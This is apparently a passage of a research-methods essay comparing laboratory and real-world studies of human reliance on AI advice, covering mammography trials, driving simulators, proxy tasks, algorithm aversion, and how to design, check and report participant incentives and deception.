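### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

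Radiologists who read screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. If a radiologist misses a cancer in the clinic, it may go untreated. When a radiologist later rereads the same mammogram for a study, the decision has no effect on the patient.

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had personally assessed in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of them had seen before. The researchers then compared the radiologists' laboratory recommendations with their original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = .035), and their performance there varied less from one radiologist to another (p < .01).

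Radiologists may have performed better in the clinic because real consequences made them more careful, or because they had more information there. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. In an earlier comparison, radiologists had ultrasound and magnified images only in the clinic.

Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same. They collected about 200 past examinations from each of ten expert readers in an Australian screening programme and asked the readers to assess their own cases again. Five of them did so both at their usual workplace and in a laboratory that resembled it. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the original clinical reports was .72 at the workplace and .73 in the laboratory. When five other experts read one set twice under identical test conditions, agreement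 between their two readings was .77. The setting therefore made little difference, and much of the disagreement with the clinical reports was probably ordinary inconsistency.

Accuracy tended to be higher in these tests than in the clinic, the opposite of Gur's result. The way the researchers chose the cases could explain this. They designed each set to contain ten cancers that the reader had originally caught and ten that the reader had missed, so the original detection rate for the set was about 50%. If a reader had an 80% chance of catching any cancer on any reading, and missed cancers only by chance, they would catch about 80% of this set on a second reading without being any more careful.

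### When cancers are rare

In another comparison, radiologists did worse when they believed the patients were real. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Half showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

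| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference was significant for missed cancers but not for false alarms. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

Radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers when mammograms were inserted into their regular work as they did in an obviously artificial session. No patient's treatment depended on the inserted mammograms, but the radiologists had no way of knowing that. Evans and colleagues think lower motivation is an unlikely explanation, and propose that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

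Laboratory research supports them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target on a screen missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did. Rarity alone can therefore produce a gap at least as large as the one between Evans's clinic and laboratory.

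Real consequences may still have made the radiologists more careful, but the rarity of cancer may have outweighed that benefit. In the laboratory, the radiologists also knew that researchers were assessing them. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* notes that readers who know a test set contains extra cancers may recall more women than usual.

Experiments on AI advice often use an aid that is wrong 30% or 50% of the time, because researchers need enough errors to measure overreliance. Participants who notice these frequent errors have more reason to keep checking the advice than people who work with a more accurate aid. The experiments could therefore understate overreliance at work, although their lack of real stakes may lead them to overstate it.

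### From reader studies to screening trials

Computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious areas on an image, did not bring the benefits in practice that early studies had suggested. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms that American radiologists read with and without it in routine work. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared about 91% of healthy women either way. Ridley's *How will AI impact image interpretation process?* describes a much smaller comparison, of four radiologists who worked both at a practice that had the software and at a hospital that did not. They recalled slightly more women at the practice, but the difference was not significant. Neither comparison assigned women to the software at random, so the patients may have differed too.

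Newer AI systems are more accurate, but laboratory studies have found that radiologists can be badly misled when these systems make mistakes. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
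|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the experiment strong evidence about the effect of wrong advice but warns against applying its percentages to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports another study, which used 60 mammograms, including 14 false negatives and 14 false positives. When the AI missed a cancer, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) than radiologists using it.

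The largest completed test in real screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%.

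*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

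Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding about 76 more cancers at screening rather than from having 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If 82 interval cancers were 19.5% of the total in the AI group, the total was about 420, and screening found about 338. The same calculation for the standard group gives a total of about 355, of which screening found about 262. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms until after the follow-up ended, or ever. The evidence that AI prevented dangerous misses is weaker, because the 95% confidence interval for interval cancers runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

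A second prospective study, AI-STREAM, also found that radiologists detected significantly more cancers with AI, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index*. These results are consistent with laboratory studies in which AI improved radiologists' average performance. They provide much less evidence on whether wrong advice misleads radiologists, as it did in the laboratory. MASAI's main results do not separate the cases in which the AI was wrong, and the AI changed both how many people read each image and what those readers saw. However, the unchanged rate of false alarms suggests that wrong warnings did not lead to many more unnecessary recalls.

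Wrong advice could mislead radiologists just as strongly in a clinic as in a laboratory and still do little harm overall if it is rare. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* sensibly treats its findings on radiologists' behaviour as relative effects, such as differences between two ways of working, rather than as rates to expect in a screening programme, because its test set contained an unusually large share of cancers. More evidence from practice should come from a trial that England began in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

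### From the simulator to the road

Driving researchers have compared simulators with real cars for decades, and the results depend on what is measured. Blaauw's 1982 study of driving on a straight road found that drivers controlled their speed similarly in a simulator and an instrumented car. They kept their position in the lane less well in the simulator, where they could not feel the car move sideways, so lane keeping had only relative validity.

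Godley, Triggs and Fildes (2002), in *Driving simulator validation for speed research*, tested rumble strips before junctions and bends. Twenty-four people drove an instrumented car and another 20 used a simulator. The strips had much the same effect on how people slowed down in both settings, but people generally drove faster in the real car. If the absence of danger had been the main difference, we would have expected faster driving in the simulator, so something else must have mattered more, perhaps how fast a given speed looked on the screen or how unfamiliar the controls felt.

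Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to manual*, made a similar comparison for automated driving. One group used a simulator and another drove a Tesla on public roads. Both handed control to the automation and took it back when a display prompted them. The times in the two settings were strongly correlated, but people generally took back control faster on the road. The risk of a real accident could explain this, as could the different drivers, vehicles and displays. The prompts also came in non-urgent situations, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would notice a failure and intervene in time.

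| What researchers measured | Validity of the simulator |
|---|---|
| Control of speed on a straight road (Blaauw) | Absolute and relative |
| Position in the lane (Blaauw) | Relative only |
| Speed near rumble strips (Godley and colleagues) | Relative only |
| Choice of route (a survey of validation studies) | Generally absolute in mid-level simulators |
| Time taken to resume control (Eriksson and colleagues) | Relative only |

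Researchers often claim absolute validity when they find no significant difference, so there may be modest gaps even in the results listed as absolute. None of these measures directly assesses trust or checking. Eriksson and colleagues asked how useful and satisfying the automation was, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the simulator and the road. But people could like a system equally in both places and still watch it more closely in one of them.

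Test tracks come between simulators and roads, because the car really moves but researchers can make the obstacles harmless. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a track until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Of these, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it, so riding in a real car was not enough to make everyone intervene. But the participants may have assumed that the researchers would not let them get hurt. The study also had no matching simulator group, so we cannot tell whether the real car made them more careful.

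### When the task differs, not the stakes

A laboratory result may also not hold at work because participants did a different task from the one people do there. Researchers who study explanations of AI advice often ask participants to predict the AI's answer. This proxy task is a convenient substitute for making the decision with the AI's help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the two tasks give the same results.

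Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. In one experiment, they learned how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a certain level. In the other, they judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI was wrong about six of the meals. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised, and each participant saw both kinds.

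| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw both explanations | 183 | 65 |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |

The preferences reversed, and the difference in trust was significant in both directions. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

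Trust was also a poor guide to performance. People trusted the ingredient explanations more than the similar-meal ones. But when the AI was wrong, people making the decision were right 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% with similar meals. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer in these cases matched the AI's, and overreliance was 52% with ingredients and 37% with similar meals.

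Stakes cannot easily explain the reversal. Participants received a fixed $2 for the prediction task and $5 for the decision task, and they did not have to eat the meals they chose. Buçinca and colleagues suggest instead that people who must predict the AI's answer have to study its explanation, while people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people in the prediction task had, possibly because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

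Paying people to predict the AI's answers accurately would not necessarily fix this problem. They would have a reason to study the AI more closely, but doctors and loan officers rarely have to predict an AI's answer in their work. A study in which people make the decision themselves for virtual points may be a better guide to that work than one in which they predict the AI's answer for real money.

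### What people say about algorithms and what they do

Answering a survey question about an imaginary algorithm is even further from real use than a simulated task is. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, doubt that the algorithm aversion in such answers reflects what people do in real life. In their example, people might favour human judgement in a survey, but it is less clear that an official who screens travellers for security risks would turn down an accurate algorithm.

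Their doubt rests mainly on a working paper by Logg and Schlund (2024), who found that people use algorithmic advice more consistently when they make actual judgements than when they respond to hypothetical situations. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) likewise found that a stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict how people used it. These findings are good reasons not to treat a survey answer as a measure of reliance. But a participant can make an actual judgement, with real advice on the screen, in a study where errors have no consequences. The difference Logg and Schlund found may therefore come from doing the task instead of imagining it.

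Field studies show that people are reluctant to use algorithms in real work as well as in surveys. Sunstein and Gaffe cite Allen and Choudhury (2022), who found that corporate IT support staff resisted an algorithm's recommendations when they foresaw wider harm to the company's systems. Longer-serving employees believed that their experience let them consider factors the algorithm left out. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that ride-sharing drivers were also averse to using algorithms when deciding where to go, a choice that can affect their income.

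These workers may have had good reasons to hesitate. Unlike a survey respondent who simply dislikes the idea of an algorithm, an IT specialist may know that a recommended repair will disrupt another system. Neither field study compared its results with the same workers' hypothetical answers about the same decisions, so the studies show that aversion occurs at work but not whether surveys exaggerate it. Sunstein and Gaffe leave open whether the gap between hypothetical and actual use is similar everywhere or limited to certain situations.

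### Why a gap cannot be assigned to stakes alone

When a decision moves from a laboratory to a workplace, several other things usually change along with the stakes, and some of them can make people check an aid's advice less even though they have more to lose. Suppose that checking takes 2 units of effort. In the laboratory, the aid is wrong 30% of the time and an error feels like losing 10 units, so the average loss from skipping a check is 3 units and the participant checks. At work, the aid is wrong 1% of the time and an error feels like losing 100 units, so the average loss is only 1 unit and the same person doesn't check. A researcher who looked only at behaviour might conclude that the laboratory had made people unusually cautious, even though an error feels ten times as bad at work.

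Time pressure can widen this gap. A participant with fifteen student records to read has little else to do, while a support officer who opens another record may keep somebody waiting. In the example, this would raise the cost of checking above 2 units. Some experiments set tighter deadlines than people face at work, and the error is then in the opposite direction.

Differences in expertise also make it harder to compare simulated tasks with real work. Experienced workers may open fewer records because they know which ones matter, so less checking doesn't necessarily mean more overreliance. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions better than beginners did, but they were still wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. An experiment with students and a field study of specialists could therefore give different results even if both groups faced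 the same stakes.

Legal liability is one of the stakes in real work. Like other kinds of accountability, it could lead people both to check an AI's advice more and to defer to it more. A radiologist who fears being sued for a missed cancer has a reason to look at the scan again, but also a reason not to overrule an AI warning. A single measure of reliance would not capture both effects.

Similar results in the two settings are no easier to interpret. If real consequences raise checking in a workplace by 15 percentage points and rarer errors lower it by the same amount, the workplace and the laboratory will have identical checking rates. Virtual stakes would then look like a perfect substitute for real ones, but the rates would differ if the aid's reliability changed.

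## How should a study choose, check and report its stakes?

Researchers who test AI advice online seldom explain why they put a particular sum at stake. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI system's help. Fifty-two of them mentioned a bonus. The review reports that 41 mentioned only base pay, but its other totals (83 papers with base pay, 47 of which also had a bonus) imply 36. Only 12 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results, and five discussed how the researchers had told participants about the payment.

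Participants on flat pay may still have something to lose. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for money, whoever posts a task can reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and with a lower approval rating. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked workers there to find 20 typing errors in an article. Workers who were guaranteed payment if they found at least one error found 1.5 fewer errors on average than workers without the guarantee. Some participants in flat-pay studies of AI advice may therefore have been working to avoid rejection. Researchers who want a group with nothing at stake should guarantee its pay.

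### The Incentive-Tuning Framework

Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers design payment in five steps:

1. Decide what the payment is for, such as fair compensation, careful work or imitating the pressure of a real decision.
2. Set base pay to suit the time, effort and skill that the task requires, using minimum wages, platform guidance and a pilot study.
3. Decide whether a bonus would serve the purpose. If so, choose its size, the behaviour that earns it and the rule that turns performance into money.
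4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider whether the scheme worked and how it might have influenced the results.

The first step can rule out an otherwise attractive bonus. Kaur and colleagues apply the framework to a trip-planning experiment that paid 20p for each correct answer. They decided against a larger bonus for being right when the AI was wrong. It would have discouraged overreliance, but the aim was to see how appropriately people relied on the AI without encouragement.

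The framework is a useful checklist, but Kaur and colleagues only applied it to two published designs and did not rerun the experiments. They also leave open whether bonuses and penalties make the stakes feel higher. Their suggested questions for participants are mostly about fairness and motivation, so researchers could complete all five steps without measuring perceived risk.

### A worked example

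To study how bank staff would use an AI system that recommends approving or refusing loans, researchers can take money from a participant's bonus after each error. But in a study of medical diagnosis, harm to the patient would have to be virtual.

The costs of the two possible errors should be in the same ratio for participants as they are at work. If a default costs the bank £5,000 and turning away a reliable borrower costs it £1,000 in lost profit, the ratio is 5 to 1. By the formula for unequal errors, staff should then refuse anyone whose chance of defaulting is above one in six, or about 17%. If both errors cost participants the same, they should refuse only applicants whose chance is above 50%. Participants would then be right to approve someone with a 30% chance of defaulting, whom the bank should refuse.

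The bank's losses are only a starting point for setting the stakes. Loan officers may hear about every default but never learn that someone they refused would have repaid, so an unnecessary refusal may hardly trouble them. The researchers could ask loan officers how serious they consider each error before setting the ratio between the two penalties.

The penalties must also be large enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose the study has 30 applications. The AI recommends approving 20, of which 2 would end in default, and refusing 10, of which 2 would have been repaid. Participants can open an applicant's credit file, which takes 20 seconds and always shows whether that applicant would default. For someone who values their time at £9 an hour, 20 seconds are worth 5p.

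| | Penalties of 50p and 10p | Penalties of £1 and 20p |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from checking a recommended approval | 5p | 10p |
| Average saving from checking a recommended refusal | 2p | 4p |

With the smaller penalties, this person has no reason to open any file, but with the larger ones they should check only the approvals.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) presents a general method for checking stakes by comparing what a perfectly rational participant would earn with and without the information. In its example, people use a weather forecast to decide whether to salt a road. Ignoring the forecast earns an average of 92.0 cents per decision and using it perfectly earns 94.3 cents, only 2.5% more, so participants have little financial reason to look at it. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025), the researchers set payments so that the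 best use of a display earned 35% more than ignoring it.

Suppose everyone in the loan study receives £4 plus a £5 fund from which the larger penalties come. Someone who follows all the advice loses £2.40 and leaves with £6.60. Someone who also checks every recommended approval leaves with £8.60, 30% more.

Real workers do not calculate this precisely, so a pilot should test whether they notice the bonus. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, which had a base payment of 50 cents, a 5-cent bonus had little effect. Larger bonuses improved the work, with diminishing returns.

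Higher pay can also change behaviour even when it does not depend on performance. Workers who received an unconditional extra dollar found 1.3 more errors than workers on base pay alone, and so did workers who could earn a dollar by doing well. The loan study should therefore give its flat-pay group the same average total pay as the group that faces penalties. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake the effect of better pay for the effect of having something to lose.

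Ho and colleagues also suggest a simple test of whether a bonus could improve performance at all. Researchers run a small pilot with flat pay and check whether people who spend longer on the task do better. Bonuses improved performance in the two tasks where they did, proofreading and spotting differences between images, and had little or no effect in the two where they did not, transcribing handwriting and transcribing speech. Four tasks are not many, and slower workers may differ from faster ones in other ways, but the test is inexpensive.

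Participants also need enough information to work out the best decision. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 39 studies of AI advice that had reported flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 had told participants enough to identify the best decision, even in principle. In the loan study, participants need to know both penalties and how often each kind of recommendation is wrong, which they could learn from practice cases.

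Hullman and colleagues add that researchers should judge decisions by the same rule they use to pay participants. If the loan researchers charge five times as much for a default but report plain accuracy, participants who sensibly refuse applicants with a 30% chance of defaulting will count as wrong 70% of the time.

### Paying for each decision or for reaching a target

Some researchers pay a bonus only to participants who reach a target. Kaur and colleagues quote a study that paid $1 for taking part and another $5 for accuracy above 65%. If such a study had 20 decisions, participants would need at least 14 correct answers to earn the bonus. The table shows how much a correct 17th answer would add to the expected bonus of someone who knows their score and is right 70% of the time.

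| Correct answers so far | Needed from the last four | Value of getting the next one right |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | None | Nothing |
| 13 | 1 | 14 cents |
| 12 | 2 | 95 cents |
| 11 | 3 | $2.21 |
| 10 | 4 | $1.72 |
| 9 or fewer | Out of reach | Nothing |

People who have already earned the bonus, or can no longer earn it, have no financial reason to check the remaining advice. Paying 25 cents per correct answer would also cost at most $5 per person, and every decision would affect how much they earn.

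Hiding the score does not solve the problem if people know roughly how good they are. Before the task begins, a correct answer matters only if exactly 13 of the other 19 are right. Its expected value is therefore

$5 × P(13 of the other 19 are right)

The same bonus creates a stake of 96 cents for an average participant, who is right 70% of the time, but only 3 cents for one of the best, who is right 90% of the time, and 4 cents for one of the worst, who is right 40% of the time.

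Ho and colleagues' results partly fit this reasoning. Workers who had to find 25% or 75% of the errors other workers found to earn a bonus caught about one more error than the group without a bonus, though the difference for the 25% target was not quite significant. A 100% target produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

Penalties for each decision can also stop working. A participant who approved all 30 loans would use up the £5 fund after five defaults and have nothing left to lose. Researchers can prevent this by paying for one decision that they draw at random at the end. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), one participant in ten received such a bonus, worth $7 if they had judged a randomly drawn candidate correctly and 50 cents if not. Each participant judged five candidates, so a correct answer added

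$6.50 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 13 cents

to the expected bonus. Every decision counted equally, but paying so few people may weaken the incentive, as it did in one of the dictator games.

### Checking that participants felt the stakes

A participant may understand a penalty without caring about it. The most direct check is to ask participants about perceived risk, preferably with separate questions about how likely an error seemed and how bad it would be, since a cover story can change both.

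For virtual settings, Vereschak and colleagues also mention presence questionnaires. These can supplement questions about risk but not replace them, because a participant can feel present in a virtual bank and still not mind losing its money.

Researchers should measure perceived risk more than once, because it can fade during a study, as it did on the virtual ramp. Asking about it after every decision would lengthen the study and keep reminding people of the danger. Asking one or two questions after each block of decisions is a reasonable compromise.

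Belief in a cover story is harder to measure. Many researchers use suspicion probes, which are questions about whether participants guessed a study's true purpose or doubted what they were told. The Association for Psychological Science's *Suspicion probes* reports that researchers have used these for decades without testing experimentally whether they work. According to *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, several studies have found that participants who reported suspicion still behaved as if the deception had worked. Excluding everyone who reports doubts may therefore discard useful data. Reporting the results with and without these participants is safer.

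Belief in a payment is easier to test because it involves a number. The loan researchers could check whether participants understand the payment rule by asking how much they would receive after two defaults and three unnecessary refusals. They could then check whether participants believe the rule by asking how sure they are that they will be paid that amount.

Participants' behaviour is further evidence of whether the stakes mattered to them. If those who face penalties open more credit files or take longer than those on guaranteed flat pay, the stakes probably did matter. But a study that tests whether stakes increase checking cannot also use more checking as its manipulation check. Unchanged checking doesn't prove that people were indifferent to the stakes either, because they may not have expected the files to help.

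### Limits on what participants can lose

Researchers cannot expose participants to serious injury, and fair pay rules limit how much money participants can lose. Prolific, a company that recruits online participants, requires researchers to pay at least £6 an hour, not counting bonuses, and recommends £9 or more. Any penalty therefore has to come out of a bonus, so online participants can lose money they expected to receive but not their own savings.

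Higher stakes can also lower hourly pay by making people work more slowly. Suppose the loan study takes 20 minutes for someone who checks nothing and almost 27 minutes for someone who checks all 20 recommended approvals. Base pay of £3 would give the first person £9 an hour but the second only £6.75. The £4 in the example gives the second person £9 an hour. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from participants' median completion time, so a researcher who budgets for quick workers may underpay.

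Low pay may affect a study's results as well as its participants. Prolific cites Aksoy and Nevo (2025), who found that people's lowest acceptable wage was related to their attention span and economic preferences, so a badly paid study may attract an unusual group. Prolific earns fees on these payments, so it benefits from higher pay, but the argument is plausible.

A virtual fall can cause real fear even though participants lose nothing. Researchers should describe the danger before people put on a headset and let them stop at any time without losing pay. These precautions tend to remove from the sample the people the danger would affect most, as probably happened in the virtual ramp study. Researchers should therefore report how many people declined, dropped out or were too distressed to continue.

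### Does deception about bonuses weaken later studies?

Researchers can make people believe that money is at stake and then pay everyone the same however well they perform, as Johnson did. In *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, participants heard that their accuracy would affect their pay, but all of them received €15. The researchers report that every participant had believed this.

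Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* permits temporary deception about bonuses. Researchers must recruit only people who have said they are comfortable with deception, and must explain and resolve it afterwards. The American Psychological Association has a stricter rule, quoted in *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, which allows deception only when a study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Participants must also be able to withdraw their data. In most studies of AI advice, an honest method is feasible because researchers can pay the bonus they promised.

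Experimental economists generally forbid deception, partly because they fear that people who discover it will stop believing instructions in later studies. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested this with 261 people who played a trust game for money. About half thought their partner was another person when it was a computer, and they learned the truth before leaving. A few weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to another experiment.

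| | Deceived | Not deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 51% | 58% |
| Women who returned | 43% | 66% |
| Men who returned | 65% | 48% |
| Made inconsistent choices between gambles | 14% | 3% |

The overall difference in return rates was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rate about 19 percentage points lower among deceived people to one 5 points higher. The difference among women was significant even after a correction for multiple comparisons. Deception may therefore change who takes part in later studies more than how many do. Among the people who returned, those who had been deceived and those who had not did not differ significantly in generosity or cooperation. The gap in inconsistent choices was only nine people against two, and it could reflect who came back rather than a change in individual behavior.

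Other research suggests that deception affects beliefs more than behaviour. Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, draw this tentative conclusion from earlier work, including a 2012 experiment by Barrera and Simpson. In that experiment, people who were deceived expected more deception but did not act differently in later experiments. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study by Krasnow and colleagues (2019) of more than 600 people. Those who had experienced deception before were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people behaved much like trusting ones.

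These findings are less reassuring for research on stakes, because a participant who doubts that a penalty is real has less reason to check the aid. Jamison and colleagues deceived participants about their partner, not their pay, and did not test whether the deceived participants responded less to a later promise of money. Until someone tests this, researchers who promise fake bonuses risk weakening the incentives in other researchers' studies.

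### What a report should state

Kaur and colleagues offer a template for describing payment, along with an online collection of payment schemes from past studies. The template covers the purpose of the payment, the base rate, the bonus rule, the reasons for each, and the average and median amounts participants received. Readers who want to apply a study's results elsewhere also need to know how the likelihood and consequences of an error in the study compare with those at work. The table shows how the loan researchers could report this comparison.

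| What to state | Loan study |
|---|---|
| What an error cost, and whether the loss was real | £1 for a default and 20p for an unnecessary refusal, taken from a real £5 bonus |
| Guaranteed pay | £4, or £9 an hour for someone who checked every recommended approval |
| Relative cost of errors | 5 to 1, matching the bank's losses but perhaps not how staff see them |
| How often the aid was wrong | 2 of 20 recommended approvals and 2 of 10 recommended refusals, with the bank's own rates for comparison |
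| What checking cost and saved | 20 seconds per file, for an average saving of 10p on approvals and 4p on refusals |
| What participants knew | Both penalties, and the aid's error rates from practice cases |
| Comparison group | Guaranteed flat pay with the same average total |
| Evidence that people felt the stakes | Perceived risk after each block, expected payment and files opened |
| Deception | None |
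| Who took part | Online workers rather than loan officers, with the number who dropped out |
| Claim about real stakes | Direction only, unless the sample was large enough for an equivalence test |
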